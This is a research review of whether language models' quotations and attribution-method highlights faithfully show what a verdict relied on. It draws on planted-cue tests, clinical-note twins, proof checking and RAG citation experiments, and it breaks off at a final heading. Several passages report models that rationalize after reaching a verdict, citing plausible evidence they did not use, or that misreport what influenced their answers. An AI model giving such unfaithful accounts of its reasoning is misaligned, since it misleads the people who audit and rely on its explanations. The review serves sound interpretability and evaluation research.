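Overlap seems to be evidence of faithfulness when a method is more likely to cite the error if the verdict relied on it. Suppose a deletion-based method marks the error in 60% of notes where the verdict relied on it and in 10% of notes where it did not. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, overlap raises the probability that the verdict relied on the error from 50% to 86%. Now suppose a language model cites evidence by writing a quotation, and it quotes the error 90% of the time whether or not its verdict relied on it. Overlap then leaves the probability at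 50%.

The second situation is a real possibility for written quotations. A language model has learned from human text which statements people object to, so it can find a plausible error after reaching its verdict for some other reason. A match between such citations and what people would cite is therefore only weak evidence that the cited error led to the verdict.

Attribution methods can also highlight the error for reasons unrelated to what the model relied on. For example, some tend to highlight words near the end of the input, so they would find the error more often if errors usually came in concluding sentences. To find out how far to trust a method, researchers need cases where they already know R.

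### Planting a cue so that R is known

Researchers can create such cases by planting a cue that decides the correct label, training a model on it, and confirming that the model depends on it. They can then use an ordinary overlap formula with R in place of G, so that a high score shows the explanation is faithful.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues designed a test of this kind in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) because attribution methods often disagree. When they ran four methods on the same film-review classifier, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score.

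They took short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. To each dataset they added copies of some texts with made-up tokens inserted at random positions, and they let the tokens alone decide the label. There were three kinds of cue:

- **Single token.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens decide the label only if a third token is also present.
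- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

Then they checked that the models depended on the cue. On test texts that all contained it, models trained with the cue averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, which shows that they had learned it. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the cue-trained models could not have got the label from the rest of the text.

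Finally, they ran each attribution method and took as many of its top-ranked tokens as the cue contained. The method's score was the share of these tokens that belonged to the cue. They did this for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. With three datasets and three cues, there were nine tests of each method per model.

| Method | How it scores a word | BERT, lowest to highest precision | LSTM, lowest to highest precision |
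|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Sensitivity of the output to the word | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | That sensitivity multiplied by the word's representation | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity added up along a path from a blank input | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | A simple model fitted to the effects of hiding random words | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

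(Integrated gradients and LIME have several settings. These figures are for ones that did comparatively well.)

Gradient size was excellent for BERT, but for the LSTM it often found only one of the two cue tokens. Gradient times input always found the single-token cue in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context cue in long reviews. A comparison with human marks could not have exposed these failures, because nobody would mark a made-up token as a sign that a film is good.

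The check on reliance is weaker for the two-token cues. Every text in that test set contained the complete cue, so a model could have reached 100% on the token-in-context version by reading the deciding token and ignoring the third token. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by inserting lone tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. But the near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that the insertions worked, so an attribution method that found only one of the tokens may sometimes have been right.

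### Why planting a cue is not enough

A model may ignore a planted cue if it can get the answer another way. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this problem in an earlier study of dog and bird pictures, in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. A model trained on these pictures could score highly using either the background or the animal alone, so nobody knew which it relied on. The earlier researchers had nevertheless assumed that a faithful explanation must highlight the background.

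They make the other features less predictive by reassigning the labels, keeping each original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A model that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the original features don't help predict the new labels and this limit is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% must be using the cue. A model could beat the limit by luck, but with 200 test images the chance of getting 95% right by guessing is less than 1 in 10^40.

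They trained 100 image models to tell similar bird species apart, after reassigning the labels at random and adding a cue, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness, to the images in one class. Seventy of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. A faithful heat map for these models should have put nearly all its weight on the altered region. SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% there on average. An evenly spread map would have put 40% there, because the altered region covered 40% of the image on average.

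For text, they assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model predicted more than 97% of the labels correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet articles received 8.6% of its attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%. A person explaining a positive label would have marked words about taste, so a perfectly faithful explanation here would have had almost no overlap with human marks.

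They also tested models like Lei and colleagues', which predict from selected words alone. These did much better, and nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of a review followed the label, the models sometimes also selected articles from the other half. So even when R has to lie within C, C can contain words that made no difference.

A verdict can also rely on the absence of something. If only positive images have a watermark, a model may answer "negative" because it finds none. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore count the place where the watermark would have been as part of the correct answer. A detector that judges a clinical note error-free may likewise be relying on the absence of any error, in which case there is no passage to quote.

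### Newer tests on language models

Several later studies have adapted this idea to language models. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue, inserting one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, and trained GPT-2 on the result. With the names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the misleading actor's name into a test review lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points, from about 77% with the original name. The model relied only partly on the names, since many of its predictions stayed the same after the swap. They then tested how well attribution methods separated the planted names from random ones. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention heads did better than integrated gradients.

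In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) put the cue in the prompt. The prompt included examples such as "aa" becoming "aaaa", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed that the rule was to add two. They tested whether an explanation would pick out that example from ten, where a random choice succeeds 10% of the time.

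Deleting examples one at a time generally worked best across six models, which is unsurprising because the task becomes ambiguous without the decisive example. Using gradient size often worked better than more elaborate methods. Asking the model which example was most informative worked better in larger models, but no method was reliable across all the tasks. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the tasks and excluded wrong answers. The fine-tuning matters because a model that picked one of the two rules at random would still be right half the time.

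A third design uses the model's answer to infer what it relied on. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of a Newport-based football club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory. When two passages name different cities, the answer shows which passage the model used.

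In tests on five language models, a method adapted from research on the models' internal workings did best of four attribution methods, but all four became less accurate as the passages grew longer. Deletion and integrated gradients also tended to favor the later of two passages, while the two attention-based methods favored the earlier one. On clinical notes, this kind of position bias could raise or lower an overlap score depending on where the errors were.

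### Do models' own reports pass?

These tests mostly concern attribution methods, while an error detector usually writes its own quotation. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correctly report whether they relied on a user's suggestion. They asked a question with a suggested answer and required the model to end its response by naming what it had relied on, or saying "none". They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model hadn't adopted it, or gave the same answer in at least three reruns. They left out the cases in between.

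The reports were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the model named an influential suggestion and how often it refrained from naming one that made no difference. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named influential suggestions in 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named them in 71% of cases, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

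A rule that needs no model did better. It names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and it scored 0.76–0.89, mainly because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. But when only answers that match the suggestion are counted, the rule names it every time and its score falls to 0.50. Overlap has the same weakness, because it cannot separate the error-hitting citations that the verdict depended on from the rest.

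Training can improve these poor reports. Zhou, Sang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples whose final line correctly stated whether the suggestion had changed the answer. The model's balanced accuracy on this judgment rose from 0.49 to 0.86 overall, and from 0.49 to 0.77 among answers that matched the suggestion.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports a more encouraging result without such training. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options by giving particular weights to their attributes, then asked the models what weights they used. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have worked out these weights from general knowledge, because the fine-tuning had created them. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in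 the actual weights, so a single report could be quite inaccurate.

One study concerns a lasting preference and the other the effect of a single suggestion, which may explain some of the difference in their results. A quotation from a clinical note is closer to the second case, because it is supposed to identify what produced one particular verdict.

### From planted cues to real errors

A method that finds a planted cue may still fail on a natural one. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, methods that found a one-token cue did not always find a two-token cue, even in the same model and dataset. Gains from training may also fail to carry over to other kinds of cue. When Zhou, Sang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, it became better at reporting them, but its balanced accuracy for the results of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

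Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the model of interest, in which researchers train other models that must use a known feature and check that the explanation finds it. For clinical notes, a researcher could train a detector on notes in which only the date style predicts the label, then ask it to quote its evidence. If it quoted a diagnosis, the researcher would have good reason to distrust its other quotations, however well they overlapped the errors. Quoting the date would be encouraging, but a wrong diagnosis is a much subtler cue than a date, so the researcher would still have to test reliance on the real errors.

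## Do models cite the true error and still misjudge the text?

Zhang and Beheshti ran such a test on 680 pairs of clinical notes, each pair containing a note with an error and the same note without it. They also recorded what the models quoted, so their results show how often a model cites the true error but gives the same verdict when the error is removed.

### The notes, the models and the prompts

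The pairs come from four test sets. MS-Test, part of MEDEC, supplies 286 pairs in English. *MedErrBench* supplies 104 in English and 100 in Chinese, and MedRECT-JA supplies 190 in Japanese. MedRECT-JA has only 105 clean notes, so several erroneous notes can be paired with the same clean note, and misjudging that note can count against several pairs.

MEDEC doesn't label which notes belong together, so Zhang and Beheshti matched each erroneous note to the clean note with the most similar vocabulary. They kept the match if at least 60% of the distinct words across the two notes appeared in both. That threshold is fairly loose, since two notes with 100 distinct words each would pass with only 75 in common. Most pairs probably differ by a single sentence, as they should, but some may differ in other ways too.

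The 15 models are all open, meaning anyone can download and run them, and have 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Five have had extra medical training. Each model read one note at a time, never a pair side by side, and was given no worked examples. Each ran in four configurations, combining two prompts with two ways of generating text. The neutral prompt asked for an ordinary clinical review, while the conservative one told the model to prefer "no error" when a note was ambiguous. With each prompt, the model either always chose its most likely next word or sampled with some randomness. Across four test sets, this made 240 runs.

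### Four outcomes for a pair

A model can flag both notes, clear both, get both right, or get both wrong. The table shows how often each outcome occurred, averaged over models and test sets. The 15% comes from the paper, and the other shares are approximate, calculated from the models' average error rates.

| Outcome | Erroneous note | Clean twin | Average share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Flagged | Cleared | 15% |
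| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | 57% |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | 20% |
| Both wrong | Cleared | Flagged | 7% |

In more than three quarters of pairs, then, the verdict was the same with and without the error.

Zhang and Beheshti call the share of both-correct pairs the Both-Correct Rate. It depends on sensitivity, the share of erroneous notes that the model flags, and on specificity, the share of clean notes that it clears. A both-correct pair requires success on both notes, so the rate cannot exceed either one:

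Both-Correct Rate ≤ min(sensitivity, specificity)

For example, with the neutral prompt and no random sampling, Llama 3.1-70B flagged every erroneous note in the English *MedErrBench* set, but it also flagged 91% of the clean ones, so its Both-Correct Rate could be at most 9%. A model that flags every note has a Both-Correct Rate of zero, even if its detection F1 is fairly good.

If a model's verdicts on the two notes were independent, the Both-Correct Rate would equal sensitivity times specificity, which is 25% for a coin flip. In all 60 combinations of model and test set, the actual rate was lower, averaging 73% of this product. This is expected because the two notes are nearly identical, so whatever leads a model to flag one is usually present in the other.

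The same definitions give another useful relation. Sensitivity counts the both-correct and both-flagged pairs, specificity counts the both-correct and both-cleared pairs, and the four shares add up to 1. It follows that:

Both-Correct Rate − both-wrong rate = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The left side is the difference between how often the correction moved the verdict in the right direction and how often in the wrong one. The difference matters because a verdict can also change for irrelevant reasons, such as random sampling or a small change of wording. Such changes should be about equally likely in either direction, so the number of both-wrong pairs roughly indicates how many both-correct pairs are due to luck.

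### Are the models really worse than a coin?

Thirteen of the 15 models had an average Both-Correct Rate below 25%. The table shows six of them alongside a coin flip. The both-wrong rates are calculated from the relation above and are approximate, because the published sensitivity and specificity include some unpaired notes.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
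| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 51% | 28% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 74% | 26% | 5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64% | 51% | 20% | 5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as below random pairwise discrimination, which seems too harsh. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right and 25% exactly backwards, so it doesn't distinguish the two notes. MedGemma 27B gets slightly fewer than 25% of pairs right, but that is about four times as many as it gets backwards. Most of these models can therefore tell an erroneous note from its twin to some extent, although they rarely change their verdict between the two. Gemma 3-4B, however, shows almost no discrimination.

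The evidence is stronger for the paper's warning about ordinary scores. On MS-Test, the three models with the highest detection F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. Models that flagged more notes tended to have a higher F1 and a lower Both-Correct Rate. The pattern was weaker on the English *MedErrBench* set, where two models were in the top three on both measures.

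The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Llama 3.1-70B's Both-Correct Rate on that set ranged from 9% to 45% across the four configurations. Without random sampling, switching from the neutral to the conservative prompt cut the share of clean notes it flagged from 91% to 38%. So its verdicts on many notes depended on the prompt's wording, and an auditor could not have learned this from any quotation from the note.

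Medically trained models did better than general models of the same size and family in four of five comparisons. MedGemma 27B, for example, had more than twice the Both-Correct Rate of Gemma 3-27B. Size helped less consistently. Qwen 3 scored 17% with 4 billion parameters, 12% with 8 billion and 28% with 32 billion.

GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, did much better, with a Both-Correct Rate of 42.3% on MS-Test compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Its balanced accuracy of 0.69 implies that it got only about 4% of pairs backwards. This result comes from two runs, one with each prompt.

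There is less evidence on larger proprietary models. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MEDEC, but the models judge each note on its own, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they would change their verdicts if the errors were corrected. Today's best models are considerably stronger than any of these, so the low rates of the 15 open models may not apply to them.

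### What the models quoted

For the both-flagged pairs, the most common kind of failure, Zhang and Beheshti checked whether the model's quotation from the erroneous note matched the sentence containing the error, and whether its quotation from the clean twin matched the corrected sentence. The results fall into five categories. The percentages below come from the paper's counts, pooled over all models and configurations.

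| Category | Quotes the wrong sentence in the erroneous note? | Quotes the corrected sentence in the clean twin? | MS-Test | *MedErrBench*, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hit | Yes | Yes | 39% | 75% |
| Error note only | Yes | No | 30% | 12% |
| Clean note only | No | Yes | 6% | 7% |
| Neither | No | No | 17% | 5% |
| No usable quotation | – | – | 7% | 2% |

On MS-Test, the average model quoted the wrong sentence in 69% of both-flagged pairs, while a sentence picked at random would have been the wrong one 12.6% of the time. All 15 models beat that baseline. In 38% of the pairs, again for the average model, the quotations matched the corresponding sentence in both notes. (The table's 39% gives more weight to models that flagged more pairs.)

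The both-hit pairs can't show whether the model judged the sentence at all, because a model that quotes the diagnosis whenever it flags a note would produce the same result. The paper nevertheless treats them as the purest case of a model that finds the right place but misjudges the text there.

The pairs with a hit only on the error note are more informative. In these pairs, the model quoted the error when it was present and something else when it was corrected, but flagged the note both times. They made up 30% of the both-flagged pairs on MS-Test, while pairs with a hit only on the corrected note made up 6%. Random variation could move a quotation in either direction, so the imbalance suggests that the error often influenced what the model quoted, even though correcting it didn't change the verdict in these pairs.

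### The clean twin as a baseline

The clean twin is a harder baseline to beat than a random sentence, because the same model may quote the same passage even when it contains no error. The paper lists every model's hit rates on both notes but uses the random sentence as its baseline. The two right-hand columns below are averages over the 15 models, calculated from that list.

| Test set | Random sentence | Hits in the clean twin | Hits in the erroneous note |
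|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Test | 13% | 43% | 69% |
| *MedErrBench*, English | 9% | 82% | 87% |
| *MedErrBench*, Chinese | 28% | 64% | 70% |
| MedRECT-JA | 10% | 26% | 42% |

On the English *MedErrBench* set, the models quoted the erroneous sentence 87% of the time, against 9% for a random sentence. But they quoted it only about 5 points more often than its corrected version. For Qwen 3-8B, the rates were 95.6% for the erroneous sentence and 95.3% for the corrected one. The 95.6% alone would overstate how well the model finds errors, since in these pairs it quoted the sentence almost as often when it was correct.

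MS-Test and MedRECT-JA give better evidence that models locate the error. On average, models quoted the erroneous sentence more often than the corrected one, by 26 and 16 points respectively. The gap was much larger for some models. On MedRECT-JA, Qwen 3-32B quoted the erroneous sentence 92% of the time and the corrected one 45% of the time. For the smallest models, the gap sometimes disappeared or reversed. Llama 3.2-3B quoted the corrected sentence more often than the erroneous one on both *MedErrBench* sets.

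Prominence is one likely reason that models quote a correct sentence so often, and Zhang and Beheshti concede that it may explain some hits. When a model is likely to flag a note, a sentence that states a diagnosis is the obvious one to quote.

The prompt makes this more likely. An "error" verdict requires a quotation, so a model that tends to flag notes has to find something to quote. The required format also puts the quotation before the verdict, and once a model has quoted some words as wrong, it would be odd for it to conclude that the note has no error. A different prompt, perhaps one that asked for the most important sentence whatever the verdict, would show whether a model quotes the diagnosis out of habit or because it judges the diagnosis to be wrong.

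Some hits in the clean twin can still be useful to reviewers. If errors usually occur in the diagnosis, it helps to know to check there. But that knowledge is about notes in general, and only the difference between the two hit rates reflects the error in the particular note. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure that difference. In MEDEC, as *Medmarks* describes it, models look for the wrong sentence only in texts already known to contain one, so the task doesn't show which sentence a model would have picked in a correct note.

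### The effect of looking only at failed pairs

All of these hit rates come from pairs in which the model flagged both notes, because a model that clears a note normally has nothing to quote. This restriction affects both comparisons.

The gap between the erroneous note and its twin would probably be wider if it included every pair. When the model judges both notes correctly, it can quote the error in the erroneous note and quotes nothing from the twin. These pairs are twice as common as pairs where the model misjudges both notes, which would narrow the gap.

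The restriction also guarantees that every hit in the analysis comes with a failed verdict. Measuring how often a correct citation goes with a verdict that depends on the error requires including the both-correct pairs. On MS-Test, about 38% of all pairs were both-flagged pairs in which the model quoted the error, and 14% were both-correct pairs. Even if the models quoted the error in every both-correct pair, only 14 of every 52 correct citations, or 27%, would come with a verdict that changed when the error was corrected. For at least 73% of correct citations, the model gave the same verdict without the error.

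This is an average over 15 open models, many of them small. GPT-5 mini would do much better, because its reported scores imply that it cleared the twins of more than half the erroneous notes it flagged. The paper doesn't report which passages GPT-5 mini quoted.

### What an unchanged verdict means

When a model flags both a note and its clean twin, correcting the error did not change its decision, but the sentence containing the error may still have affected that decision. Like the diagnosis detector in the earlier example, the model may react to any sentence of that kind, right or wrong. Only a different edit, such as deleting the sentence, would show whether it does.

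A model may also have had two objections, each enough for a verdict of "error". Suppose it notices the wrong bacterium and also objects to the dosage. It quotes the bacterium from the erroneous note, and when someone corrects the bacterium, it quotes the dosage and flags the note again. The original quotation gave one of the model's real reasons, but the verdict didn't depend on it. Some of the pairs with a hit only on the erroneous note could be of this kind. The pattern also fits a model that has already settled on "error" and then looks for the most plausible thing to quote. These two explanations have very different implications for an auditor.

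Finally, a yes-or-no verdict can hide a change in the model's estimate of how likely an error is. If correcting the error lowered that estimate from 95% to 60%, the model would still answer "error" both times. The prompt requires a confidence from 0 to 100, so comparing these numbers between twins could reveal such shifts, if the stated confidence reflects the model's estimate.

A changed verdict is somewhat easier to interpret, though it isn't conclusive for a single pair. The average model got 15% of pairs right and about 7% backwards. If it got roughly as many pairs right by chance as it got backwards, the correction made a real difference in only about 8% of pairs.

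### Does the matching rule explain the result?

The high hit rate might have come from the study's lenient matching rule. To check this, Zhang and Beheshti rescored the same quotations with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compared each quotation from an erroneous MS-Test note with every sentence in the note, and counted a hit only if the closest sentence was the one containing the error.

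Over 9,428 both-flagged cases, the hit rate was 65% with an embedding model trained on biomedical text and 67% with a general one, compared with 69% under the original rule. Models that scored well under one method also scored well under the other, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. The authors say the methods agree closely because models mostly copy the erroneous sentence word for word, which makes it easy to match by any method.

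The check shows that the quotations match the sentence containing the error. But it covers only notes with errors, so it doesn't test whether models quote that sentence just because it is prominent. A model that always quotes the diagnosis would easily pass.

The clean twins also cast doubt on whether models locate the error. If a model quotes a sentence 82% of the time when the sentence is correct, then quoting it 87% of the time when it is wrong is weak evidence that the model found the error. This doubt would remain if Zhang and Beheshti replied that they claim only localization, not comprehension.

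The doubt also affects one of their recommendations. They suggest systems that locate a suspicious passage first and judge it in a separate step, since models seem good at locating and bad at judging. This seems promising on MS-Test, where the error did lead the models to quote it. On *MedErrBench*, the locating step would mostly return the sentence that any reviewer would check anyway, so success would depend almost entirely on the judging step. Their other suggestion, to train models on pairs of notes that differ only in the error, addresses the weakness more directly.

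### Right verdict, wrong place

In mathematics, by contrast, models often recognize that a proof is faulty but cite the wrong step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, gave models numbered proofs and asked them to answer "correct" or give the number of the first wrong step. GPT-4o wrote the proofs without being told to make mistakes, and mathematics PhD students marked the first wrong step in each faulty one. Their proposed system splits a proof into small inferences and checks some of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments.

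The system running on GPT-5.4 gave the wrong answer on 65 of 350 olympiad problems. It called a correct proof faulty in 14 of these and accepted a faulty proof in 8. In the other 43, it correctly called the proof faulty but named the wrong step. It also named the wrong step in a faulty proof in 16 of its 31 errors on university problems.

The full system also located errors better than GPT-5.4 alone, even though both flagged 189 of the 197 faulty olympiad proofs. It named the right step in 146 of them, compared with 133 for GPT-5.4 alone. It did raise fewer false alarms, 14 instead of 33.

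A model that names the wrong step may still have reached its verdict for a good reason. It may have flagged an earlier step that the annotators considered loose but repairable. And because the test doesn't pair each flawed text with a corrected version, it can't show whether the verdict depended on the step the model named, even when that step is the right one.

### Different rankings for detecting and locating

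Mittal and Arike (2026) used something very close to clean twins in *C²-Faith*. They started with 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step in each so that it no longer followed from the previous ones, and three models judged the solutions.

In one experiment, the judge saw the solution up to the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps (94.7%), ahead of o4-mini (92.0%) and GPT-4.1 (82.7%). In another experiment, where the judge saw the whole solution and had to identify the bad step, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek-V3.1 last.

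Mittal and Arike conclude that the model rankings reverse between detecting an error and locating it. False alarms may be a simpler explanation for much of this reversal. DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini and 11.4% for GPT-4.1. When false alarms are subtracted, as Mittal and Arike recommend, o4-mini ranks first in both experiments and DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks last in the detection experiment.

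The judges also read the untouched versions of the whole solutions, so the limits on the Both-Correct Rate apply here too. The last column gives the range each judge's rate must fall within.

| Judge | Flags the altered solution | Names the right step | Flags the untouched solution | Possible Both-Correct Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 58% | 55% | 34–45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% | 56% | 49% | 39–51% |
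| o4-mini | 94% | 68% | 40% | 54–60% |

GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58% of the altered solutions, but it could have judged both the original and altered versions correctly in at most 45%. So for at least some solutions, it identified the altered step but would have flagged the solution even without the error. The clinical results showed the same pattern, but prominent medical terms can't be the cause here. These models are old, and o4-mini was already much less prone to the problem.

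### When verdict and location agree

Newer models do well when they are given the facts to check against. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one claim in the source passages for each of 300 questions, such as turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into 35%. Models answered the questions from the altered passages, and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged the answers against the original passages. When a judge flagged an error, it also had to name the passage that showed the answer was wrong, and it named one that the researchers had altered 94.0% to 98.5% of the time.

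Choosing a passage at random would give a much lower figure, roughly a fifth, because the full dataset has about 15 passages per question and the researchers altered about three on average. But the altered passages are the ones that contain the answer to the question, so a judge that always named the passage most relevant to the question would also score very highly, whatever its verdict on the answer.

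The verdicts seem to have depended on the error. Judges flagged 85% of answers that adopted the altered claim. Some models ignored the altered passage and gave the original, correct fact, and judges flagged none of those answers in 42 verdicts. There were only 14 such answers, and they differed from the others in more than the error. Still, the contrast is much larger than any in the clinical study.

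Selvam and Ghosh also had a person review 25 cases that looked like false alarms, and none clearly was. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error. Two others were labeling mistakes, and one was unclear. The clinical study counts every flag on a clean note as a mistake. When a model quotes a sentence in the clean twin other than the corrected one, it could conceivably have found a real error, and a clinician would have to read those quotations to find out. A real error is much less likely in the both-hit pairs, where the model objects to the sentence that contains the correction.

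### When wrong verdicts come with wrong evidence

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote their evidence and then give a verdict on examples from five datasets with human-marked evidence. Wrong verdicts usually came with worse evidence, which seems to conflict with the clinical results. When GPT-4 checked scientific claims against research abstracts, its quotations averaged an F1 of 0.76 for right verdicts and 0.11 for wrong ones. For personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the figures were 0.85 and 0.15.

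However, the drop came almost entirely from precision. On the scientific claims, GPT-4's recall was 0.77 for right verdicts and 0.75 for wrong ones, while its precision fell from 0.84 to 0.12. A likely reason is that many items have no marked evidence. A harmless comment has no marked attack, so if a model calls it an attack, anything the model quotes is automatically scored as wrong. A clean note flagged as containing an error would be scored the same way, but Zhang and Beheshti measure localization only where there is an error, so the two results are compatible.

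Elbakian and Carton also investigated why the models gave wrong verdicts by giving them the human-marked evidence and asking again. The causes varied by task. On health claims, GPT-4 gave 55 wrong verdicts. In 40 of them, it had missed much of the marked evidence and corrected its verdict once it was given that evidence. On a reading-comprehension test, GPT-4 gave 41 wrong verdicts. In 17 of them, it had already quoted most of the marked evidence and was still wrong after the researchers pointed that evidence out. The same was true of 15 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 37 wrong verdicts.

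## Does the verdict change when the cited part of the input is changed?

To see whether a verdict changes, researchers can correct an error in the text, delete the passage the model cited, keep only that passage, copy its words somewhere else, or alter something the model never mentioned. Each edit tests the model's reliance on the text in a different way, so the same citation can pass one test and fail another.

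### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues made two such measures standard with *ERASER*. Both start from the probability, p, that the model gives to the verdict it reached on the whole text:

- Comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without C). A large fall means that the verdict needed the cited evidence.
- Sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(C alone). A small fall means that the cited evidence was enough by itself.

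Suppose two models both flag a clinical note and quote the same sentence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "error" for the whole note | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the cited sentence | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| With only the cited sentence | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| With an empty note | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.02 |

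Model B has the better sufficiency score only because it outputs "error" for almost any input, including a blank page, so any quotation would look sufficient.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, correct for this by comparing each score with the model's response to an empty input. Model A's probability rises by 0.60 from the empty note to the whole note, and the cited sentence alone accounts for 0.45 of that rise, or 75%. Model B's probability rises by 0.02, and the cited sentence accounts for none of it.

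### Perfect overlap, poor scores

Carton and colleagues applied these measures to evidence that people had marked. If human marks are the standard, this evidence has a perfect overlap score by definition. If overlap guaranteed faithfulness, the evidence should also score well when a researcher removes it from the input or removes everything else.

Carton and colleagues tested four kinds of model on six datasets. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Removing the words marked as evidence lowered RoBERTa's confidence by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. On five of the six datasets, the marked words alone were also less sufficient for RoBERTa's predictions than for those of much simpler statistical models. The same marks can therefore explain one model well and another poorly, even though their overlap score is the same for both.

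Individual cases show several reasons for this. The scores below use Carton and colleagues' version of sufficiency, which is 1 minus the fall, so a higher score is better on both measures.

| Item | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A passage gives an album's release date, and the marks leave out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| A comment contains two insults, and the marks cover one | 1.0 | 0.001 |
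| A man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" in the other | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The album item does badly on both measures. A person who marks the date assumes that the passage is about the right album, but a model given only the marked words doesn't have that information.

Carton and colleagues attribute the third result to a flaw in the metric, because the model had not learned that a sitting man isn't lying down. But the low sufficiency is useful to someone who wants to know what the model relied on, because it shows that the model needed more than the two words that would be enough for a person.

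A quoted error span, like the album's release date, may not be enough on its own to support the verdict. Without the patient's symptoms, even an excellent detector might not flag the sentence that names the wrong bacterium. Poor sufficiency would then show that the quotation was incomplete, but not that the detector had not used it.

### Planting the cited words somewhere else

Researchers can also give a model a second document that it should not cite, instead of removing evidence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues did this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that answers questions from retrieved documents and cites them. They suspected that it sometimes answered from memory and then looked for a document with matching words, which they call post-rationalization.

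The researchers first collected the model's answers and citations. Then they took a short cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The added words gave no facts about penguins, so a model that cites the source of its answer should not change its response.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the new answer repeated the original statement, which happened 63–70% of the time.

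Wallat and colleagues go too far in summarizing this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized. The experiment measures how often planting words in a document leads the model to cite it, not how often the original citations named a document the model had not used. A model might draw its answer from the right document the first time and still choose its citations partly by matching words.

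### A reproduction with a control

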